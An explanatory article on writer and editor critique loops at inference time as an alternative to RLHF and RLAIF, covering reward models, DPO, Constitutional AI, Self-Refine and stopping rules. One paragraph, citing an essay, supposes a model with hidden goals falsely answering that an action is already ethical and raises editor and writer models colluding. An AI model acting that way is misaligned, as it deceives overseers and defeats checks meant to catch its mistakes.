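# Writer and editor language models in a critique loop at inference time, as an alternative to RLHF and RLAIF

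## What RLHF and RLAIF change in a model, and what a critique loop leaves unchanged

A critique loop is a way to improve a large language model's answers at inference time, meaning while the model is in use, without training it further. One model, the writer, drafts an answer to a prompt. An editor, which can be a second model or a separate call to the same one, points out problems in the draft, and the writer uses the criticism to revise it. Each critique and revision make up one round, and a loop can run for one or more rounds. The loop does not change the models' weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and determine what a model writes.

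The standard ways of making a model more helpful or less harmful change its weights. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses a model's judgements instead. Whether a critique loop can replace either method depends on what that training does.

### From predicting text to ranking answers

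In pretraining, developers adjust a language model's weights on a huge body of text so that it gives a high probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word), given the tokens before it. This trains the model to produce typical continuations, whether or not they are useful. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A model should learn that the misconception exists, but it should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

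Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the first correction. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model is trained to imitate them. For InstructGPT, the best-known early case, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on some 13,000 prompts with example answers (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the method's limits. Good examples are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness there is often no single correct answer to copy. People also find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

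RLHF and RLAIF use preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one labeled. Liu and colleagues reproduce a pair that answers a question about who the South African president is. One answer was "Jacob Zuma". The annotator preferred the other, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine answers per prompt, which yielded 6 to 36 pairs for each of about 33,000 prompts. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the labels are quite noisy.

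A reward model turns these pairs into a score for any answer. The usual recipe takes an existing language model, removes its final layer and adds an output that produces a single number. To fit that number to the labels, developers assume that the chance of a person preferring one answer depends only on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

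Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer, $y_l$ the other answer, $r(x,y)$ the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score would leave these probabilities the same.

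### What reinforcement learning does with the score

In the last step the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm nudges the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues ran this step on about 31,000 further prompts that needed no human labels at all. The goal is to find the weights that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

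The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model with those weights gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. $D$ is the collection of training prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, normally the one that came out of SFT. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the model has moved from that copy. It is the average of the logarithm of $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the answers the model now gives. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. If training makes an answer ten times as likely as it was in the starting model, the penalty lowers that answer's score by about $2.3\beta$.

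The penalty is needed because the reward model is only an estimate, and it is reasonably accurate only for answers like those it was trained on. Without the penalty, training tends to produce odd text that happens to score well.

This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues use and which makes plain what RLHF is aiming at:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

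$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The ideal trained model $\pi^*$ multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's score. If one answer outscores another by $\beta$, the odds shift in its favor by a factor of about 2.7. The formula holds for every prompt $x$. Actual training only approximates it, perhaps badly on prompts far from the training set, but still changes how the model responds to every prompt.

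Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets to the same target by a shorter road. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the equation above so that the reward stands alone on one side, then put that expression into the formula for preferences. The awkward term $Z(x)$ cancels, because both answers in a pair share a prompt. What remains is a loss that involves only the preference pairs, the model and its frozen copy:

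$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Like RLHF and RLAIF, DPO needs preference data and changes the model's weights, but it does not use a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Each training step makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and has the largest effect on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

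### Changing who labels

RLAIF replaces the human annotator with a language model, which reads the two answers and picks one. The rest of the pipeline can stay the same. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) found that this worked about as well as human labels on summarisation and on helpful and harmless dialogue. RLAIF beat an SFT baseline even when the labelling model was the same checkpoint (saved copy) as the model about to be trained.

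RLAIF is attractive mostly because AI labels cost less than human ones. Lambert, in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the 2026 cost of a single human preference label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and that of an AI label at under a cent. As a rule of thumb, Lambert considers human labels noisy but not very biased, and AI labels consistent but likely to pass the labelling model's biases on to any model trained on them. The leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

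*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three jobs that annotators might be doing: extending the designers' own judgements to new cases, providing evidence about matters of fact or public opinion, or exercising authority as representatives of the population. A model that applies its developer's written rules can do the first and perhaps some of the second, but it is hard to see how either that model or the editor in a critique loop could do the third.

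### Constitutional AI

The term RLAIF and much of the critique loop come from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). Bai and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm, so they replaced those labels with a constitution, a short list of principles in plain English.

Their supervised stage began with a model that had been trained with RLHF to be helpful but had no training against harm. They gave it prompts designed to draw out bad behaviour. In their example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then used a fixed instruction to ask the model what was harmful, unethical or illegal in its response. It wrote that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. They used another fixed instruction to ask for a rewrite,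 and the new answer advised against hacking and warned of legal trouble. The procedure can be repeated because a prompt with a revised answer has the same form as a prompt with a first answer. Each round uses a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. The model occasionally wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, and the researchers addressed this by adding a few worked examples to the prompt.

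Nobody has trained a new model up to this point. Bai and colleagues ran four rounds of critique and revision on each of 182,831 prompts, which produced roughly 730,000 revisions. People had written 42,496 of the prompts, and a model had written the rest. Bai and colleagues then used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train a pretrained model, not the one that had produced the revisions, to give the revised answers directly, without the drafts and critiques. They also included ordinary helpful answers in the training data to keep the model useful.

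The reinforcement learning stage followed the RLAIF pattern. The newly fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A feedback model then compared them against a principle and chose between (A) and (B). The label was the probability it assigned to each letter, such as 70% for (A) and 30% for (B). These labels covered only harmlessness. For helpfulness, the researchers kept 135,296 human comparisons. They trained one reward model on both sets of labels and ran reinforcement learning against it. Crowdworkers judged the resulting model more harmless than the models trained on human labels. With too much of this training, however, the model began telling people who had sent it hostile prompts that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

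Lambert remarks that Constitutional AI is known mainly for this second half. The first half has more relevant evidence for the critique loop, because Bai and colleagues used reward models built from human labels to score the revisions before any model had trained on them. Harmlessness scores rose with every round and helpfulness scores fell. When they read samples, they found that the first revision removed most of the harm and later ones added less. They warn that such scores are less reliable at higher values, so the steady rise over four rounds should be interpreted with some caution.

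"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" also tests revision without a critique. Small models did worse without the critique, but leaving it out made no noticeable difference for large models. The critiques from the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, were often inaccurate or overstated even when the revision was an improvement. In this experiment, much of the benefit seems to have come from asking a capable model to revise its answer according to a principle, and rather little from the critique. That weakens the case for an editor here, but general harmfulness is easy to spot, and a model that has just recommended a hacking app hardly needs the fault explained. A critique may help more when the fault is a wrong date or a missing qualification.

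### The exact difference

The critique loop keeps the draft, the critique and the revision from the supervised stage. It omits the fine-tuning and everything after it. In the notation above, with $\pi_E$ for the editor and $s$ for whatever standard the editor applies, one round is

$$y_0 \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x), \qquad c \sim \pi_E(\cdot\mid x, y_0, s), \qquad y_1 \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x, y_0, c)$$

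The writer drafts $y_0$ from the prompt, the editor writes a critique $c$, and the writer produces $y_1$ after reading the prompt, $y_0$ and $c$. This loop changes only the writer's input, not the weights $\theta$. Training instead replaces $\theta$ with new weights $\theta'$ and leaves the prompt unchanged.

So training changes how the model answers every later prompt, while a loop changes only the answer being revised. If the next user wants to get into a neighbour's email account, a model trained on the wifi revisions should decline at the first attempt, provided the training has generalised. A writer in a loop drafts as if the wifi conversation had never happened, so the editor has to catch the problem again, and the user gets the uncorrected draft if the editor misses it.

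Someone who dislikes the standard $s$ can rewrite it and see the effect on the next answer, whereas changing a trained model takes new data and another training run. A change to $s$ is also easy to undo. The writer reads the editor's text, so an editor with access to a document or rule the writer has never seen can pass it on. The writer's ability to use good advice limits how much the loop can improve its answers.

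The Astral Codex Ten blog essay *Constitutional AI* (2023) argues that a model trained on its own revisions may still go wrong in situations unlike its training data. It considers having the model ask itself during deployment, before every action, whether the action is ethical and how to improve it. The essay's main worry is that a model with goals of its own would not cooperate and would either refuse or reply that the action was already ethical. Giving the criticism to a separate model helps only if that model stays trustworthy and the two do not collude. A milder version of the problem can arise without hidden goals, because an editor with the same blind spots as the writer will miss the same mistakes.

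### Critics before and after Constitutional AI

Six months before Constitutional AI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI published *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They fine-tuned one model to answer questions about a passage, point out flaws in an answer, and improve an answer in response to a criticism. The self-criticism was mainly meant to help human readers. In one example, the model summarises a story's setting as a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the summary should mention that the kingdom is in a video game, and the revision places it in Minecraft. People looking for flaws found about 50% more of them when they could see the model's critiques. When the researchers had someone plant a subtle flaw in a summary, readers found it 45% of the time with help and 27% without.

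Critique was less effective at improving the answers themselves. Revising helped large models but not small ones, and revising with a critique beat simply asking for a better answer only when the model generated several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful. Sampling several rewrites without critiques and keeping the best looked at least as good for roughly the same computation. Saunders and colleagues also found that their models could often tell that an answer was flawed but not say what the flaw was, and they saw no clear sign that this gap narrowed in larger models.

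This result agrees fairly well with what Bai and colleagues saw when they dropped the critique step. Both results come from 2022 models, which were far weaker than current ones, so neither should settle how useful an editor is today. Still, they make rewriting without a critique the baseline that any critique loop has to beat.

Saunders and colleagues had used a single model as both writer and editor. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2023), in *RL4F*, used separate models. Their writer was GPT-3, which they could use only through OpenAI's interface and could not retrain. They instead trained an editor less than one two-hundredth of its size, while the writer's weights stayed fixed. Most people who want to improve a commercial model from outside face the same restriction. *Self-Refine*, from the same year, did no training for either role.

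One of the *RL4F* tasks was to put lists of words into alphabetical order, which is easy to check. GPT-3 got 63.7% of the lists exactly right on its own and 75.9% with correct critiques. With the trained editor it got 66.1%, and with only an instruction to improve the answer, 65.9%. On this task, the loop was limited by the quality of the critiques rather than by GPT-3's ability to follow them.

### A loop on top of earlier training

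Akyürek and colleagues describe their method as "orthogonal to RLHF" and note that the GPT-3 version they used had already been trained with RLHF. The writer in Bai and colleagues' supervised stage had been too. Such training is now normal. Coyne calls RLHF the dominant technique for aligning pretrained models with human aims and says DPO is increasingly popular. In the system card for Claude Opus 5 (the document that accompanies a model's release), Anthropic describes extensive training after pretraining, aimed at the values in its constitution. It also says that paid workers contribute through "preference selection" and other tasks.

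Nearly every model someone might use as a writer or editor has therefore already had preference training, and a critique loop depends on that training. The writer has to follow an instruction to revise, and the editor has to notice what a reader would object to. A model with only pretraining does neither reliably, and Bai and colleagues start from a model trained to follow instructions.

A team that uses a commercial model inherits the developer's preference training, so a critique loop is an alternative to RLHF or RLAIF only in a limited sense. The team can avoid a further round of training for its own purpose, in which it would, for example, collect preference pairs about how its legal summaries should read and change a model's weights to match.

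## Running the loop step by step

A critique loop needs three prompts (to draft, to criticise and to revise) and a short program that passes text between the models.

1. The writer receives the request $x$ and produces a first answer, $y_0$.
2. The editor receives the request, the current answer and the standard $s$. It lists what is wrong and ends with a verdict, either "approve" or "revise".
3. If the verdict is "approve", the loop ends.
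4. Otherwise the writer receives the request, the current answer and the critique, and produces a new version.
5. A program or a model compares the new version with the current one and keeps the better of the two.
6. The loop goes back to step 2 until the editor approves or the rounds run out, and then returns the version it has kept.

In pseudocode, with $N$ as the largest number of rounds allowed:

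```
best = writer(x)
repeat up to N times:
    c = editor(x, best, s)      # a new context every time
    if c approves best:
        leave the loop
    new = writer(x, best, c)
    if better(new, best):
        best = new
return best
```

Each round takes two model calls, or three if a model does the comparison. When a revision fails the comparison, the next round starts from the old version with a new critique.

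Anthropic's *Evaluator optimizer* (2024), a code example of the same pattern, gives two signs that a task suits the pattern: feedback demonstrably improves the model's answers, and a model can give that feedback. You can easily test the first by criticising a few drafts yourself and seeing whether the writer can use your feedback.

### A refund reply in two rounds

This illustration is invented. On 20 March a customer, Ms Ortega, writes to a shop that the kettle she bought on 3 March for £34 has stopped working. She wants her money back and asks whether she has to pay the postage. Under the shop's returns policy, customers who return faulty goods within 30 days get a full refund within five working days of the goods' arrival, and the shop supplies a prepaid label. The shop also has four house rules for replies:

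1. State the refund amount and when the shop will pay it.
2. Promise nothing beyond the returns policy.
3. Apologise once.
4. Use no more than 60 words.

Both models receive her message, the policy and the rules. The writer's draft is:

> Dear Ms Ortega, I'm so sorry your kettle has stopped working. We'll refund you in full today. Please post it back to us using the attached prepaid label.

The editor's first critique is:

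> Rule 1: "refund you in full" gives no amount. Write "refund you £34".
> Rule 2: "today" is sooner than the policy allows. Write "within five working days".
> Rule 3: "Sorry again for the trouble this has caused" is a second apology. Delete it.
> Rule 4: met.
> Verdict: revise.

The writer makes all three changes:

> Dear Ms Ortega, I'm sorry your kettle has stopped working. We'll refund the £34 within five working days. Please post the kettle back to us using the attached prepaid label.

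This version is better, but the editor's own suggestion has left a fault in it. In round two, the editor reads the new text without its earlier critique:

> The draft meets rules 1, 3 and 4, but not rule 2. "Within five working days" sounds as if the days count from now, but under the policy they count from the kettle's arrival. Adding "of receiving the kettle" would fix this.
> Verdict: revise.

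The second revision is:

> Dear Ms Ortega, I'm sorry your kettle has stopped working. We'll refund the £34 within five working days of receiving the kettle. Please post it back using the attached prepaid label.

The draft broke three rules, the first revision broke one, and the second broke none, so both revisions pass a comparison that counts broken rules. The loop ends here if $N=2$. With $N=3$, the editor would read the reply once more and should approve it.

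### Self-Refine

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) used a single model as both writer and editor. For each task they wrote prompts containing a few worked examples, and the model then criticised and revised its draft up to four times. In the example critiques, they identified the words to change and suggested a revision that would probably help. In one illustration, a function adds up the numbers from 1 to N in a loop. The critique is that the code is slow and brute-force, and that the formula n(n+1)/2 would be better. The revised function uses the formula.

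The paper tests the method on seven tasks with three OpenAI models. Each cell in the table below gives the result for the model's first answer, then the result after the loop.

| Task | Measure | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | preference, % | 8.8 → 30.4 | 11.4 → 43.2 | 3.8 → 36.2 |
| Replying in a dialogue | preference, % | 36.4 → 63.6 | 40.1 → 59.9 | 25.4 → 74.6 |
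| Inventing an acronym | preference, % | 41.6 → 56.4 | 27.2 → 37.2 | 30.4 → 56.0 |
| Making code readable | well-named variables, % | 37.4 → 51.3 | 27.7 → 63.1 | 27.4 → 56.2 |
| Making code faster | programs optimised, % | 14.8 → 23.0 | 23.9 → 27.5 | 27.3 → 36.0 |
| Writing a sentence with 20–30 given words | coverage, % | 28.0 → 37.0 | 44.0 → 67.0 | 15.0 → 45.0 |
| School mathematics | problems solved, % | 64.1 → 64.1 | 74.8 → 75.0 | 92.9 → 93.1 |

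The preference rows give the share of head-to-head comparisons that each version won, with ties making up any remainder. GPT-4's reported 49-point gain on dialogue means that judges chose the revised reply about three times as often as the first one. That gain is not comparable with a 9-point rise in the share of programs optimised, but the paper's headline average of about 20 points combines both kinds of figure.

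The loop barely improved results on mathematics because the editor rarely noticed mistakes. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. When an outside source identified which answers were wrong, GPT-3.5 gained about 5 points, but GPT-4 gained less than one. Although current models are far better at mathematics, an editor will still approve errors it doesn't notice.

Madaan and colleagues also compared specific feedback, generic feedback such as "Improve the efficiency of the code", and no feedback. ChatGPT optimised 23.9% of programs at the first attempt, 24.8% after revising without feedback, 26.0% with generic feedback and 27.5% with specific feedback. On sentiment reversal, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and zero without feedback. On acronyms, generic feedback did nearly as well as specific feedback (54.0 against 56.4). Critiques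 therefore helped more here than they had for the large models in Constitutional AI, though how much they helped depended heavily on the task.

Self-Refine examined 35 cases in which the loop had failed to improve code or mathematics. In 61% the critique proposed the wrong fix, in 33% it put the error in the wrong place, and in 6% the writer misapplied a good critique. Improving the editor's prompt will therefore probably help more than improving the writer's.

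The loop also beat plain resampling, unlike the critiques of Saunders and colleagues. People preferred the loop's output to all four of ChatGPT's independent answers.

### What the editor sees

The pseudocode gives the editor a new context in every round, containing the request, the current answer and the standard. This context leaves out the conversation in which the writer produced the draft, mainly because models are poor at correcting text presented as their own.

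*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own answer. In one example, which gives 3 as the answer to 1 + 1, the model corrected the error in the user's message but not in its own answer. Across 14 open models that were not trained for extended reasoning, the success rate was on average 64.5% lower for errors in the model's own answer. Tsui traces this to fine-tuning data, in which writers almost never stop to correct themselves. Presenting an error as someone else's helped much less when models had made the error naturally and failed to catch it. They then caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of such errors.

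A more direct test of fresh contexts gave an uncertain result. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. Reviews were scored by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that are correct. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, a review in the session that had produced the text scored 27.1%, and a second review in that same session scored 21.7%. In the first version of the paper, Song claimed that the fresh session beat all the alternatives. After excluding a run with unreliable records, Song now claims only that it beat a repeated review in the same session. The fresh reviewer still missed nearly three-quarters of the planted errors.

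Song's fresh reviewer saw only the finished text. A second fresh reviewer also saw the original instructions and scored 23.8%, but the difference between the two scores could be due to chance. Hiding the request from the editor makes little sense in a critique loop, because an editor that has not read Ms Ortega's message cannot tell whether the reply answers her question about postage.

Separating the editor from the writer also makes the editor easier to adjust. Anthropic describes a loop for designing web pages and building applications. Its developer found that models confidently praised their own mediocre work. A separate editor was also lenient at first. It identified real problems but dismissed them as minor and approved the work. The developer read the editor's logs for judgements that seemed wrong and changed its prompt, and after several rounds the editor was reasonably strict. The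 developer found this much easier than making the writer critical of its own work.

The writer should normally have the standard too. Anthropic's developer gave the design criteria to both models, and even the first designs were noticeably better than those from a model prompted without them. Some of the apparent benefit of a loop may therefore come from giving the writer the criteria, which takes one call.

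### What a critique should contain

An editor can check a draft against the whole standard in one call or against one rule per call. *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, scores each criterion in a separate call so that the judge cannot excuse a failure on one criterion because of a success on another. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested both methods on 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion. They used separate calls as their main method because a good impression on one quality can raise the scores for others, but their main conclusions were the same either way. Separate calls multiply the number of requests by the number of criteria, but they found that the cost rises far less.

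Both works concern LLM judges, which only score answers, whereas an editor's comments also have to be consistent with each other. One call per rule suits the refund reply because its rules are few and mostly independent. But if one rule requires more explanation and another requires fewer words, an editor given both can suggest a sentence to cut, while two separate editors may give the writer conflicting comments.

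For each fault, a useful critique quotes the faulty words, names the rule they break and proposes a fix. The quotation shows the writer where to work, lets a program check that the words occur in the draft, and discourages vague comments. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (2025) found that, after a few turns, vague feedback often stopped helping or made the text worse, while targeted feedback reliably changed the quality it was aimed at.

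The editor must also be allowed to report no flaws. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) instead requires exactly three, so that the critique is never empty. That guards against the automatic approval that hurt Self-Refine's results in mathematics, but it would have forced the editor in round two of the refund example to invent two flaws. It also means the loop can't stop when the editor approves the draft. *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (2026) has the editor list its findings, suggest a plan for fixing them and end with KEEP or REVISE, and the revision call runs only after REVISE. Other loops, such as Reflect, which the next section describes, score the draft before revising it.

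### Patching the draft or rewriting it

The writer can either change only the passages that the editor quoted or rewrite the whole answer. Changing only the quoted passages protects what was already right, and a program can enforce that limit. *RINI* (2026) corrects claims about what a research proposal contributes by replacing at most four exact passages. A program checks that each passage occurs once in the original and that the edits are small enough. If the check fails, *RINI* keeps the original.

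*MemMend* (Shi and Li, 2026) provides the best comparison. It covers 1,986 questions about long conversations, where a typical fault is a list with one item missing. Its editor writes the replacement text, so it also does the writer's revising. The editor may make up to three exact replacements, and the old answer stays in place if two proposals in a row break the rules.

| Method | Word overlap with reference (F1) | LLM judge's score | Revision calls |
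|---|---|---|---|
| Answers before revision | 63.40 | 82.31 | 0 |
| Repeated rewriting | 48.22 | 77.71 | 5,958 |
| Critique, then rewriting | 61.97 | 86.04 | 5,958 |
| Selective patching | 67.17 | 88.35 | 938 |

Repeated rewriting left the answers worse than no revision. The table exaggerates the advantage of patching, though, because selective patching also did not revise answers that looked safe, and because word overlap penalises a rewrite for adding words, even true ones. When Shi and Li used the same selection and evidence for both methods, patching beat rewriting by only about 0.8 points of F1, with no clear difference in the judge's score.

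Patching can't fix some faults. *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to suggest edits sentence by sentence. The paper notes that such edits may miss problems that require reordering an argument, though manual inspection found no notable cases. Creative work gives a stronger reason to rewrite. In Anthropic's design loop, nine rounds on a museum website produced a polished but predictable page. In the tenth, the writer discarded it and built a three-dimensional gallery that visitors walk through, which patching would not have produced. For a refund reply or a legal summary, patching is the safer default.

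### How much history to keep

In Self-Refine, every revision prompt included all earlier drafts and critiques so that the model could avoid repeating its mistakes. Later evidence suggests that old drafts can instead make repeated mistakes more likely. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu et al., 2026) tested 11 models on problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles, with and without one or two wrong solutions in the prompt. Wrong solutions typically lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points, even though the models were instructed to verify each one before writing their own. On one set of hard competition problems, a single wrong solution reduced the accuracy of the open model GPT-OSS-20B from 52% to 18%, while GPT-5 stayed at about 88%.

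Labelling the solution as wrong did not remove the effect. In a number puzzle whose solutions can be drawn as trees, the new attempts still had a similar structure to the wrong one. GPT-OSS-20B became less accurate when it repeatedly revised its own answers, while taking a majority vote over independent attempts steadily improved accuracy.

Cheng and colleagues chose hard problems and supplied only wrong drafts in the main test, so their figures overstate the harm in an ordinary loop, where much of the draft is sound. Correct drafts in the context generally helped. Still, the result is a reason to give the writer only the current version and the latest critique. *Double-Checker* (2025), a loop whose model is trained for the task, also keeps only the last answer, without the reasoning behind it, mainly to save space. When a problem has one right answer and the draft is badly mistaken, starting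 over may work better than revising.

The editor needs even less history. Song's worst result came from the reviewer that could see its own first review, although that reviewer also worked in the original session. *Science or Slop?* (2026), which tests ways of improving AI-generated research papers, has its reviewer write a new review from the current manuscript each round, so that the comments apply to the revised paper. But an editor with no memory can ask for a detail in one round and ask the writer to remove it in the next. Giving the editor a short list of settled points, without the old drafts, should prevent most of these reversals.

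### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of rounds, and most of the gain usually comes early. In Self-Refine, the code optimisation score, averaged over three models, rose from 22.0 to 27.0, 27.9 and 28.8 over three rounds. Scores for writing sentences with required words improved for longer, from 29.0 to 40.3, 46.7 and 49.7, perhaps because there were more omissions to repair. *GIER* (2025) ran five rounds on a fact-checking task, and the amount of supporting evidence included in the answers changed by +8.3%, +5.4%, +1.7%, +0.1% and −0.9% in successive rounds. Two or three rounds is a sensible limit for short texts, though Anthropic used 5 to 15 for web designs.

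Stopping when the editor approves saves calls on drafts that are already good, but an editor that approves too readily ends the loop too early. The loop also needs a limit, since some editors never approve. *Cycle-of-Thought* (2026), which answers questions about tables in document images, stops when the editor reports that no changes are needed with a confidence of at least 4 out of 5, or after three rounds. *Training-Free Inference-Time Self-Reflection and Cost-Bounded Early Stopping for Large Language Models* (2026) combines a verdict of CONFIRMED, an optional confidence threshold and a maximum number of generations.

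A program can also stop the loop once the changes between revisions stay small for several rounds. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) proposes this rule after finding that successive revisions change the text less and less. The rule detects wasted effort but doesn't measure quality. As *Toward Epistemic Stability* points out, two nearly identical answers can share the same omission.

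If each version has a trustworthy score, the loop can weigh the likely gain from another round against its price. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, worked this out for a loop that always keeps its best version. Let $q_t$ be the best score after $t$ rounds, on a scale from 0 to 1, $v$ the value of raising the score from 0 to 1, and $k$ the cost of a round. Their result amounts to stopping as soon as

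$$v\cdot\mathbb{E}\big[\,q_{t+1}-q_t \mid q_t\,\big]\;\le\; k$$

The left side is the expected value of one more round. Looking one round ahead is enough because the best score never falls and, in their data, the expected gain shrinks as the score rises, so a round that isn't worth its price now won't be worth it later. The rule therefore reduces to stopping at a threshold score, which is the same in every round. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a round cost about one cent. If a perfect program is worth a dollar more than a useless one, another round is worth running only while the expected gain in score is above 0.01.

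Hammar and colleagues estimated the gains from ten rounds on each of 50 programming tasks, using three models. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds. On 50 other tasks, the threshold balanced quality and cost better than any fixed number of rounds from one to six. They scored the code by running it and measuring its time and memory use. A refund reply can't be measured this way, and a model's score for it is a much less reliable basis for such a calculation.

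Sometimes it is best to skip the editor. Shi and Li sent an answer to the editor only if the writer had declined to answer, the question was about a list or quantity, or the answer was longer than 20 words. This used 54% fewer revision calls than reviewing nearly everything and lowered the judge's score by 0.67 points. Anthropic's developer switched from a review at every stage to a single review at the end when a stronger model became available, and concluded that the editor is worth using only on tasks the writer cannot yet do reliably alone.

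### Which version to return

An earlier version is often better than the last. *Refine-n-Judge* (2025) ran revisions without any comparison step and found that the ninth answer beat the sixth only 40% of the time. When a model compared each revision with its predecessor and the loop kept only improvements, later answers were consistently better. Anthropic's developer regularly preferred a design from the middle of a run to the final one. Self-Refine had the same problem when writing acronyms, because improving one quality could make another worse. In one run the scores out of 25 were 11, 17, 12 and 17, so stopping at the third version would have produced a result five points worse than the second. For that task the loop scored every version and chose among them.

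*When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (2026) treats choosing which version to return as a separate problem from deciding when to stop. The loop in the pseudocode handles this by never replacing a version with a worse one, which works only if the comparison is sound. A program should do the parts of the comparison that can be made exact, such as counting words or checking that "£34" appears. A model can judge the rest, preferably without being told which version is newer.

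Revisions can damage a draft, but a comparison that is too strict can block good ones. Shi and Li tested a chain in which a second model call had to verify each edit. In one case, the verifier rejected the editor's proposal to replace the vague answer "Nature" with the correct "Sunsets". Over all the questions, that chain made 2,493 revision calls and received a judge score of 87.11, while the version that relied on mechanical checks made 938 calls and scored 88.35.

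## Giving the editor a standard to judge by

In RLHF, annotators show what they want by choosing between answers, and nobody has to put the standard into words. A critique loop has no such choices to learn from, so someone must either write the standard down or let the editor use its own.

An open request for criticism, such as "What is wrong with this reply?", lets the editor choose its own standard. A constitution gives the editor the same principles for every request. A rubric lists criteria for a single request and usually comes from a model. Tests and tools supply facts, such as a word count or the result of running a program. A reward model's score could also serve as the standard, but training the reward model requires preference data.

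| Standard | What it needs | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Open request | One sentence in the editor's prompt | Obvious faults, or a first trial of the loop |
| Constitution | People to write the principles and keep them up to date | Many requests with the same demands, such as a shop's replies |
| Rubric for each request | An extra model call and reliable background material | Requests that differ widely from one another |
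| Tests and tools | Something a program can run, count or look up | Code, arithmetic, word limits, quotations |

A loop can combine several of these.

### How much the standard matters

LeVine, Evers and colleagues (2026), in *RubricRefine*, compared several standards on the same tasks. Seven models wrote short programs that had to call several software tools and pass results from one to the next. Each loop ran for up to five rounds. The table gives the share of programs that returned the right answer, averaged over the models.

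| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| First answer | 62% |
| Best of five answers, by the model's own rating | 62% |
| Loop with free-form critique | 64% |
| Loop that runs the program and reads the result | 74% |
| Loop with one fixed rubric | 78% |
| Loop with a rubric for each task | 86% |

Free-form critique lowered success for five of the seven models, by 3 to 6 points. The average rose only because the two open-weight models gained 21 points each.

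Running the program helped less than checking it against a rubric without running it, because the loop that ran the program revised it only after an error message, and most of the faults produced none. In one example, a program passes "-pool" to a hotel-booking tool, meaning "no pool". The tool has no such option, but the program runs to the end and returns the wrong hotel. A test is useful in a loop only if it covers the faults that occur. When LeVine and colleagues replaced the model's checks with a program that examined only the form of each tool call, the results were worse than with no loop.

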